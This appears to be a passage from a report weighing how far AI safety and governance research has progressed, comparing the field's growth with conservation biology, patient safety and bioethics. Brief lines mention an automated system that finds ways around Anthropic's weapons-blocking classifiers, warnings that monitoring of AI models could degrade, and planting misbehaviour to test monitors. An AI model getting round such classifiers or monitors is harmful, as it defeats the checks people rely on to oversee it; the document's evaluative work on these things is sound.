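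Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. It had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but this proved difficult. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

These changes look like learning in some respects. DeepMind's team made predictions, reported that the predictions had failed, and changed its methods. Some of the newer tools also build directly on one another. Anthropic's Jacobian lens averages measurements from many positions in a text to identify the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Their version mostly discards these positions and adds an improvement from a variant called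 the R-lens. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. They describe the result as preliminary, but they have released the code, so others can check it.

The original programme nevertheless failed to reach its goal. DeepMind's team admits it would have progressed much faster if it had used proxy tasks from the start. One critic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of unsolved safety problems, replied that the outcome was entirely foreseeable and blamed the community's "genius worship culture".

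Another commenter thought the new approach was the mistake, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could not have explained in advance what their theories would be good for. If so, the change may cause the field to miss discoveries that would have taken 15 years, and no indicator will record the loss. Others replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. DeepMind's team does not rule out that the ambitious approach could work with more time, and does not ask everyone to stop pursuing it.

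The best interpretation is that the programme failed and some researchers learned from it. But Anthropic changed its approach partly in response to new demands. Interpretability researchers would have started investigating the growing number of incidents even if full explanation had been going well. The two teams' conclusions are also not independent, because DeepMind's team used Anthropic's audit as its main example.

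Two company teams are also only a small part of the field. To test whether other researchers have learned the same lesson, someone could measure the share of new interpretability papers that compare their method with a simpler one on a practical task. If that share does not rise after 2025, the lesson has not spread far.

### What a cumulative result in governance would be

A governance finding could become a basis for later work if researchers test a policy and find that it works, a regulator adopts a method that researchers developed, or a prediction comes true.

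The usual way to test a policy is to compare places with and without it:

effect = change where the policy applies − change where it does not

Suppose reported AI incidents rise from 20 to 50 a year in states that require companies to report them, and from 20 to 30 elsewhere. The law's estimated effect is 20 extra reports a year. The increase probably reflects better reporting rather than more accidents, so a successful law could seem to have made things worse. The comparison also fails if companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, because the law then affects the other states too.

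The catastrophes that concern many governance researchers are too rare to count. No published study seems to have shown that an AI law reduced a severe risk. Evaluators could instead measure earlier steps, such as whether companies ran a required test and whether the result changed or delayed a release.

A company's own commitment may be the closest thing to a tested policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The company uses classifiers to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways around them. Its goal was to build an internal method that found such weaknesses at least as well as all those outsiders combined, and it had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. It built an automated system, compared it with the outsiders' findings on its biological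 weapons classifiers from April to September, and declared the goal met on 6 October.

The goal had a date and a standard of comparison, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome itself. An outside judge would make such results more credible. Finding more weaknesses is only a step towards safety, because the company still has to fix them.

Regulators can learn from research without adopting its methods. *EvalSafetyGap* describes a review for the European Commission's research centre that found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor incentives and the risk of gaming. It cautions against relying on benchmarks alone in policy decisions. If regulators had made an early benchmark the legal standard of safety, companies might now be optimising for a flawed test. Regulators who were slow to adopt benchmarks may therefore have understood the research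 better than those who adopted them quickly.

AISI warned in a May 2026 report that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. The findings about GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 fit that warning, but a warning that something could happen is hard to test. A specific prediction, such as "Next year's leading models will solve twice as many hard problems without written reasoning", would be much easier to test.

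### Indicators and how people can game them

The measures in the table are most useful together, because tricks that improve one often leave another unchanged. For example, training a model on a benchmark's questions will not help it in a replication with new questions.

| Indicator | What it can show | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, staff and funding | How many people and how much money the field has attracted | Rename existing work, or split one result into several papers |
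| Retention and co-authorship | Whether researchers stay and work across groups | Add co-authors who contributed little |
| Average citations | Whether other researchers notice the work | Cite friends, or choose a fashionable topic |
| Relative citations | Whether a paper gets more notice than similar ones | Choose a weak comparison group |
| Safety benchmark scores | Whether models handle a known risk better | Train on the test questions, or report only tests that improve with general ability |
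| Benchmark's correlation with capabilities | Whether scores reflect more than general ability | Choose models or capability tests that give a low figure |
| Replication rate | How far to trust published findings | Repeat only the safest results, or leave failures unpublished |
| Use by companies and governments | Whether a method seems worth its cost to someone | Announce a method but run it only where it makes little difference |
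| Detection of planted misbehaviour | How well a monitor works | Plant cases that are easy to catch |
| Revised research programmes | Whether evidence changes what people work on | Present a change of fashion or funding as a lesson learned |
| Policy evaluations | Whether a rule changed what companies do | Choose an outcome that is easy to improve, such as the number of forms filed |
| Dated goals and predictions | Whether people can foresee or deliver results | Set easy goals, word them vaguely or judge one's own success |

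## How other fields founded by a mission grew

AI safety's share of papers at the leading conferences grew by about 62% a year from 2019 to 2025. To judge whether that is unusual, we need to know how fast other fields founded by a mission grew when they were young. Good comparisons include conservation biology, which biologists founded to protect the diversity of species, and patient safety, whose founders wanted to reduce injuries caused by medical care.

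### How to compare fields of different ages

Few fields have an obvious founding date. Meffe (1997), in *Conservation Biology and the Preservation of Biodiversity*, put the age of conservation biology at 10, 15 or more than 20 years, depending on which event counts as its beginning. The choice affects how much a field appears to have grown since its founding. Seven years passed between the first conference on conservation biology and the vote to set up its society, and a field that grows by 20% a year becomes 3.6 times as large in that time.

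A workable rule is to count a field's age from the year people first organised around its mission. For AI safety that is roughly 2015, when industry researchers joined the two small institutes that had done almost all the work. For AI governance it is 2018, when Dafoe published the first broad research agenda. AI safety is therefore about 11 years old in 2026, and the fairest comparison is with other fields at that age.

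As with AI safety, a field's share of papers is a safer guide to its growth than the raw count. *Invasive species denialism* (Boltovskoy, Sylvester and Paolucci, 2018) discusses a list, compiled by two other researchers, of publications that played down the harm done by species people have introduced outside their native range. The two researchers' graph of these publications climbed steeply from 1990 to 2016. But the academic items on the list made up only about 0.2% of the 27,426 academic works on introduced species that Boltovskoy and colleagues found from the same years, and that percentage was falling.

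The same correction makes the growth of research on introduced species look less impressive. Output in the relevant sciences rose from 226,626 papers in 1990 to 699,041 in 2016, or 4.4% a year. The number of papers on introduced species grew faster, mainly between about 2000 and 2010, and then their share levelled off. AI safety's share of papers at the leading conferences will have to level off too, because if it kept growing by 62% a year from 6.1% in 2025, it would reach 100% by 2031.

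A fair comparison also needs fields that stalled, which are easy to forget. Suppose people launch 100 fields and 20 of them thrive. Historians write about all 20, but only 10 of the other 80. Someone who reads all the histories will think that two thirds of new fields thrive, when the true figure is one fifth.

### Conservation biology

Curt Meine tells the early history of conservation biology in a chapter of Sodhi and Ehrlich's *Conservation Biology for All* (2010). The biologist Michael Soulé adopted the name around 1976 and convened the first conference in 1978, which brought together academics, zookeepers and wildlife conservationists. Participants voted to organise the Society for Conservation Biology at the end of a second conference in May 1985. One of the society's first acts was to appoint an editor for a new journal, whose first volume appeared in 1987.

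In *What is Conservation Biology?*, Soulé (1985) defined the field by its goal of providing principles and tools for preserving biological diversity. Soulé called it a crisis discipline, whose practitioners must act before they know all the facts, and compared its relation to ecology with that of surgery to physiology. In western New Guinea, for example, logging and resettlement were advancing so fast that the Indonesian government set up a system of national parks. No biologist had visited two of the largest areas recommended for protection, although they seemed likely to contain species that lived nowhere else, and later expeditions confirmed that they did. By 1985, development around the parks had ruled out all but minor changes to the boundaries.

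Soulé also tried to list the field's assumptions, separating claims about nature from value judgements. The claims about nature included rough thresholds. A population's risk of dying out by chance rises steeply below 10 to 30 individuals, and inbreeding does lasting damage when the effective number of breeding individuals is below 50 to 100. The main value judgement was that the diversity of organisms is good, which Soulé said nobody could test or prove.

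Conservation biology acquired institutions quickly. More than 200 people attended the Society for Conservation Biology's first annual meeting in June 1987, and universities set up new courses and graduate programmes. The society had over 9,000 members in 2004, according to its *A global community of conservation professionals*. These two figures don't give a growth rate, because only some of a society's members attend its meetings.

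Publication figures are available for one part of the field, the planning of nature reserves and other conservation areas. *Core concepts of spatial prioritisation in systematic conservation planning* reports that the number of new papers roughly doubled every five years from 1995, or grew about 15% a year. If all research in the surrounding sciences grew by 4.4% a year, these papers' share of it grew by about 10% a year. The papers appeared in 37 journals up to 1995 and in 273 in 2006–2010.

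Some critics called conservation biology a fad that followed fashionable ideas and temporary funding. Others said it was a new name for work that foresters and wildlife managers had been doing for years. AI safety researchers have faced similar suspicions of relabelling existing work.

*Correlates of Research Effort in Carnivores*, an analysis of 16,367 papers on carnivores published from 1900 to 2010, offers a partial test of whether the new field changed what biologists studied. The yearly number of papers rose, but the trend in the proportion about species at risk did not change significantly after 1985. This gives the critics some support, but the founders cared about whole ecosystems as well as single species, and research on carnivores may have needed less redirection than research on insects or plants.

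Meffe assessed conservation biology when the field was about 12 years old, close to AI safety's age now. By then it had textbooks and degree programmes, and universities were training the first students as conservation biologists, whereas the founders had all come from other specialities. Meffe credited the field with changing how American agencies managed land. Some agencies had begun to use fire where it occurs naturally, and managers had imitated a natural flood in the Grand Canyon.

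Meffe also thought the field was too academic, had neglected the oceans and meant very little to the general public. Meffe left the field's effect on the loss of species itself to be judged later. Meffe acknowledged that much of the assessment was personal opinion. Other causes may also have contributed to the changes in land management.

Nine years later, *A Mission-Driven Discipline* (Meine, Soulé and Noss, 2006) described how the field had borrowed from the social sciences and prompted change in related fields. The account is favourable, but Soulé had founded the field and was hardly neutral.

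*Relationship between conservation biology and ecology shown through machine reading* (Hintzen, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2019) gives better evidence of how conservation biology later developed. The researchers used a program to identify topics, defined as groups of words that tend to occur together, in 32,104 articles published in 16 journals from 2000 to 2014. Conservation biology moved away from ecological topics and towards society and policy, especially after 2005, while ecology changed little. Of the citations from conservation biology articles to others in the collection, 86.7% were to conservation biology and 13.3% to ecology.

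By then the field had at least 24 journals, but Hintzen and colleagues say its most important ecological principles still dated from its founding and rested on mid-twentieth-century theory. They suggest that conservation biologists came to see social and political causes as decisive, and perhaps also began to doubt that newer ecological theory was useful in practice. A field founded by a mission can evidently thrive for decades without drawing much on new theory from its parent science.

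Its leading figures later disagreed about the mission. Kareiva and Marvier (2012) proposed a "conservation science" that would seek to benefit people and biodiversity together. *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces Kareiva's unease to a court case in the early 1990s. He testified in favour of restricting logging to protect the spotted owl, while loggers sat at the back of the courtroom with their children on their laps. Soulé defended the older view that nature has value in itself. AI researchers have a comparable argument about whose harm "safety" should cover, but it began much earlier in their field's history.

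The society survived the dispute. Adams (2025), in *SCB Transition*, describes a recent reorganisation and a successful international congress in 2025, forty years after the vote in Michigan.

### Sustainability science

Sustainability science studies how people can meet their needs without ruining the natural systems they depend on. Its founding date is hard to determine. Luís Bettencourt and Jasleen Kaur collected about 20,000 papers by 37,000 authors, dating back to 1974. The university press release *After 25 years, sustainability is a growing science that's here to stay* (2011), about their study, implies that the field began around 1986.

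The number of authors grew 8.7% a year, doubling every 8.3 years. At that rate it would have grown about twentyfold between 1974 and 2010. The estimated number of technical AI safety researchers grew by the same factor in eight years. Anyone who wrote a single paper counts as an author, while the AI safety figures are full-time equivalents, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap in growth rates.

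The count of sustainability papers is very broad. Social science supplied 34% of the output, biology 23% and engineering 22%. The largest subject within biology was weed management, which made up about 4% of the whole sustainability field. Some weed management researchers may have seen themselves as agricultural scientists who happened to use the word "sustainable".

The authors came from 174 countries. Those in Washington published more than those in any other city, well ahead of Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area, and regional centres included Nairobi, Cape Town and Beijing. AI safety has been much more geographically concentrated. The dedicated organisations started mainly in Oxford, London and the Bay Area, though research in China is growing fast.

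Bettencourt and Kaur concluded that sustainability science had become cohesive during the previous decade, when most of its authors came to belong to large collaboration networks. If the field began around 1986, this took about 15 to 25 years. AI safety and ethics researchers seem to have formed one large connected group sooner, but they mostly come from machine learning, where many people already worked together, whereas sustainability scientists had to build links between economists, engineers and biologists.

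Bettencourt could not tell from the field's cohesion whether its research would succeed. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Bettencourt said a legitimate scientific practice now existed, but that nobody knew whether it would solve the problems it set out to address.

### Patient safety

Patient safety has a much clearer starting point. In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, published *To Err Is Human*. It estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and called for halving errors within five years. The US government then set aside $50 million a year for research on the subject.

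The effect on publications is unusually well documented. Four reviewers, who did not know what the study was meant to test, read the titles and abstracts of 12,416 articles from MEDLINE, the main index of medical literature. They kept the articles that were mainly about patient safety or medical error, and did the same for federal research awards. The table compares the five years before the report with the five years after it. The last column shows the figures expected if the earlier trend had continued, at 3% a quarter for articles and 62% a year for awards.

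| Measure | Before the report | After the report | Earlier trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety articles per 100,000 in MEDLINE | 59 | 164 | 107 |
| Original research articles per 100,000 in MEDLINE | 24 | 41 | 43 |
| Patient safety awards per 100,000 federal research awards | 5 | 141 | 56 |

Patient safety articles of all kinds nearly tripled as a share of the medical literature, growing about 23% a year. They ended up about 50% more common than they would have been if the earlier trend had continued, but original research was no more common. Most of the extra articles must have been editorials, letters, reviews, news and guidelines. The fraction of patient safety articles that reported original research fell from 41% to 25%.

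Five years was probably too short to see the full effect on research. Awards did not jump until the 2001 fiscal year, and researchers who won them might then need several years to collect data and publish. Original research fell by about a fifth when the report came out, but afterwards grew faster than before, at 5% a quarter. Awards also grew from a base of fewer than 20 in five years, and a second major report on patient safety in June 2000 may have contributed to the growth.

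The report seems to have changed what people wrote about. The most common subject had been malpractice. After the report it was organisational culture, as attention moved from blaming individuals to fixing the systems they worked in.

Leape and Berwick's *Five Years After To Err Is Human* credited the original report with greatly increasing concern about injuries to patients, and asked whether care had become safer. The United States had no comprehensive national system for monitoring harm, so nobody could say with confidence whether errors had fallen at all, let alone by half.

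Thirteen years after the report, the evidence was still discouraging. Shojania and Thomas, in *Trends in adverse events over time*, cite a study of 10 American hospitals that found no significant fall in the rate of overall or preventable harm. The researchers had picked hospitals active in patient safety, so they might have expected better results than average. In another study, a third of patients at three hospitals with a good reputation for safety work suffered harm, though the study was not designed to measure change over time.

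The research may still have been useful despite these results. Hospitals may have been slow to adopt it, and staff who look harder for errors will find and record more of them. But progress is much easier to measure in patient safety than in AI safety, because injuries to patients are common enough to count. If more than a decade of research and public money produced no clear fall in those injuries, growth in AI safety papers is weak evidence that a much rarer harm has become less likely.

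### Two fields that stalled

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) reports on Open Philanthropy's search for earlier cases of field building. The cases include two fields that grew very slowly.

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at low temperatures after medicine can no longer sustain them, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by 2015 companies had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Eric Drexler and a few others began promoting it in the mid-1980s. In 2003 the American government launched a large nanotechnology programme, which largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

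Both fields may have failed simply because their central claims were doubtful. Muehlhauser noticed that advocates in both fields sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of the established scientists whose work was closest to theirs. Those scientists, cryobiologists in one case and chemists in the other, resented the publicity and tried to keep the newcomers out. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed the rules of their societies to block new members who supported cryonics, and threatened to boycott the only company that supplied suitable storage vessels.

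Muehlhauser was very unsure whether these quarrels made much difference. The doubtful claims could even have caused the quarrels, since scientists are more likely to exclude people whose ideas they think are wrong.

AI safety had some of the same risk factors, including poor relations with researchers in neighbouring fields. But mainstream researchers took it up instead of shutting it out, and they now write most of its conference papers.

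### What philanthropists achieved elsewhere

Bioethics is Muehlhauser's most thoroughly researched case. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised ethical questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians, philosophers and others began working on them full-time.

Philanthropists paid for much of the early work. The Rockefeller Foundation and other donors supported the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969 and published what soon became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second centre in 1971. Within three years, that centre had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. In 1973 the Kennedy Foundation also funded the first full programme in medical ethics at a medical school.

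Bioethicists were ready to advise government commissions and courts when they needed help in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required one. A 1983 survey found ethics committees in 4.3% of larger hospitals. A presidential commission encouraged hospitals to set them up, and 60% had one by 1985.

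Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders of bioethics spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Even multiplied by ten, a generous allowance for inflation, that is $100–200 million, less than half of the roughly $570 million that AI safety funders awarded in 2025 alone. AI safety therefore does not seem to have been short of money compared with bioethics, although bioethicists had no computing to pay for. The bioethics donors were also lucky that commissions and courts needed experts just as the field could supply them.

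The John A. Hartford Foundation set out in the early 1980s to enlarge American geriatrics, the medical care of old people. The field was small but already had journals and professional societies, so the foundation did not have to create it. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million for training, research and new centres. Muehlhauser concludes that many of the grants worked well and some disappointed, but finds it hard to judge whether the money was well spent.

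Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, grew with much less money. The Olin Foundation and other conservative donors contributed at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989. Much of the early growth came from one organiser, Henry Manne, who ran seminars for law professors and judges. By 1990, 40% of American federal judges had attended one. The field also had plenty of easy problems to work on. Douglas Baird, later dean of a leading law school, recalled that someone could spend six weeks on an area of law and write a revolutionary article about it.

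Muehlhauser mainly concluded that the obvious methods, such as funding conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. The cases cannot show how often, because Muehlhauser chose them partly for their resemblance to AI safety and partly because good histories existed, and historians tend to write about fields that succeeded. Muehlhauser spent less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, which includes law and economics, and warned that impressions of the less thoroughly studied cases were especially likely to be wrong.

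Growth can also come from events that no funder planned. Gallup found that the share of Americans who chose air and water pollution as a problem deserving more government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Foundations helped start many environmental groups, but the largest ones came to depend mainly on individual donors. AI safety papers multiplied after the release of ChatGPT, so funders should be cautious about how much of that growth they credit to their grants.

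### AI safety and governance beside the other fields

The growth figures in the table measure different things for different fields, and only those for patient safety and AI safety are shares of a parent literature.

| Field and starting year | Early growth | Main funders | Journals and training | Effect on the harm or goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics, 1969 | Medical schools requiring a course: none of 94 in 1972, 84% of all schools in 1984 | Foundations and a federal agency | Leading journal within a few years; medical school programme in year 4 | Changed laws and hospital practice; people dispute whether for the better |
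| Conservation biology, 1985 | Over 9,000 society members by year 19 | Foundations and scientific organisations | Journal in year 2; degree programmes by year 12 | Agencies changed how they manage land; effect on species loss unclear |
| Molecular nanotechnology, mid-1980s | Very little | Philanthropists | Little acceptance in established science | Goal not reached |
| Sustainability science, about 1986 | Authors up 8.7% a year, 1974–2010 | Sources in many countries | Papers spread across many disciplines | Unknown in 2011 |
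| Patient safety, 1999 | Share of medical articles up 23% a year | US government | Special issues and series in leading journals by year 5 | No significant fall in 10 hospitals, as reported in year 13 |
| AI safety, 2015 | Share of conference papers up 62% a year, 2019–2025 | Coefficient Giving and AI companies | No peer-reviewed conference of its own by year 11; many fellowships | No measured effect on severe risks |
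| AI governance, 2018 | Papers in one index up 62% a year, from three in 2018 | Coefficient Giving and governments | Conferences on AI ethics since 2018 | No measured effect on severe risks |

AI safety grew faster than every other field with an available growth rate. Its own academic institutions developed more slowly than those of bioethics and conservation biology. The last column is weak for every field, including the old ones. Bioethics has the clearest results, but they are changes in rules and education, which are easier to observe than a reduction in harm.

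### How AI safety differs from the other fields

AI safety may have grown faster partly because its parent field was growing so fast. A simple calculation can separate the two effects:

growth factor for papers = growth factor for the field's share × growth factor for the parent literature

Patient safety's share of the medical literature grew by 23% a year. If that literature grew about as fast as the sciences that Boltovskoy and colleagues measured, at 4.4% a year, the number of patient safety papers grew by 28% a year (1.23 × 1.044). If medicine had grown as fast as machine learning, at 29% a year, the number would have grown by 58% a year. AI safety papers grew by 109% a year. Machine learning's faster growth therefore explains a little under half of the difference between patient safety and AI safety, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the rest comes from a faster rise in AI safety's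 share of its field.

The calculation also leaves out that growth in the parent field can make the problem harder. More AI research can create new hazards and make old safety results obsolete, whereas more ecology research does not make species die out faster.

Another difference, though a smaller one than it seems, is that companies building the most powerful AI systems also employ many of the people who study the danger. Hospitals cause the injuries that patient safety researchers study, and employ many of those researchers. Meffe noted that a lot of conservation biology took place outside universities, some of it in industries that extract natural resources.

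Muehlhauser's cases suggest that it matters who funds a field. The first conservative public-interest law firms in the United States depended on local businesses, which often abandoned their free-market principles when government intervention would have helped them. In a 1980 report, Michael Horowitz told the movement's donors that this dependence was a weakness. The donors moved their money to more independent organisations, which later won more important cases. By analogy, safety researchers at an AI company can expect support for work that improves its products, but less for work that would delay them.

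Baker, one of the historians Muehlhauser quotes, argues that outsiders gained authority over medical ethics in America because the medical profession had left the subject to each doctor's conscience. In Britain and the Netherlands, medical societies kept control, and bioethicists had much less influence. The leading AI companies work on safety themselves, and by Olson's count they employ several hundred safety staff. Independent researchers may therefore find it harder than American bioethicists did to become the recognised experts, except on questions that the companies neglect.

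AI safety is also not the only field that has published quickly. Its researchers can post a preprint or forum article as soon as they finish it, while medical researchers usually had to wait for a journal. But Baird recalled writing articles on law and economics that a major law review accepted within four days of the original idea. More importantly, a constant delay does not change a growth rate. If every paper came out a year later, the growth curve would start a year later and be just as steep. Preprints can make a field look larger at a given age, but they cannot explain why its share of papers at peer-reviewed conferences grew so fast.

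Preprints make the founding of a journal a poor milestone for AI safety. Conservation biologists needed a journal because, judging by the critics' hostility, existing ones did not welcome work that crossed so many disciplines. AI safety researchers could already use forums, preprint servers and the large machine-learning conferences.

Training may be a better basis for comparison. Meffe thought it important that universities had begun to educate a new generation as conservation biologists, about 12 years after the field organised. AI safety, at a similar age, relies heavily on fellowships of a few months. Many fellows have or are working towards a machine learning degree, so they may know the parent field well, but they have much less time to study the safety literature, including the ideas that earlier researchers tried and gave up.
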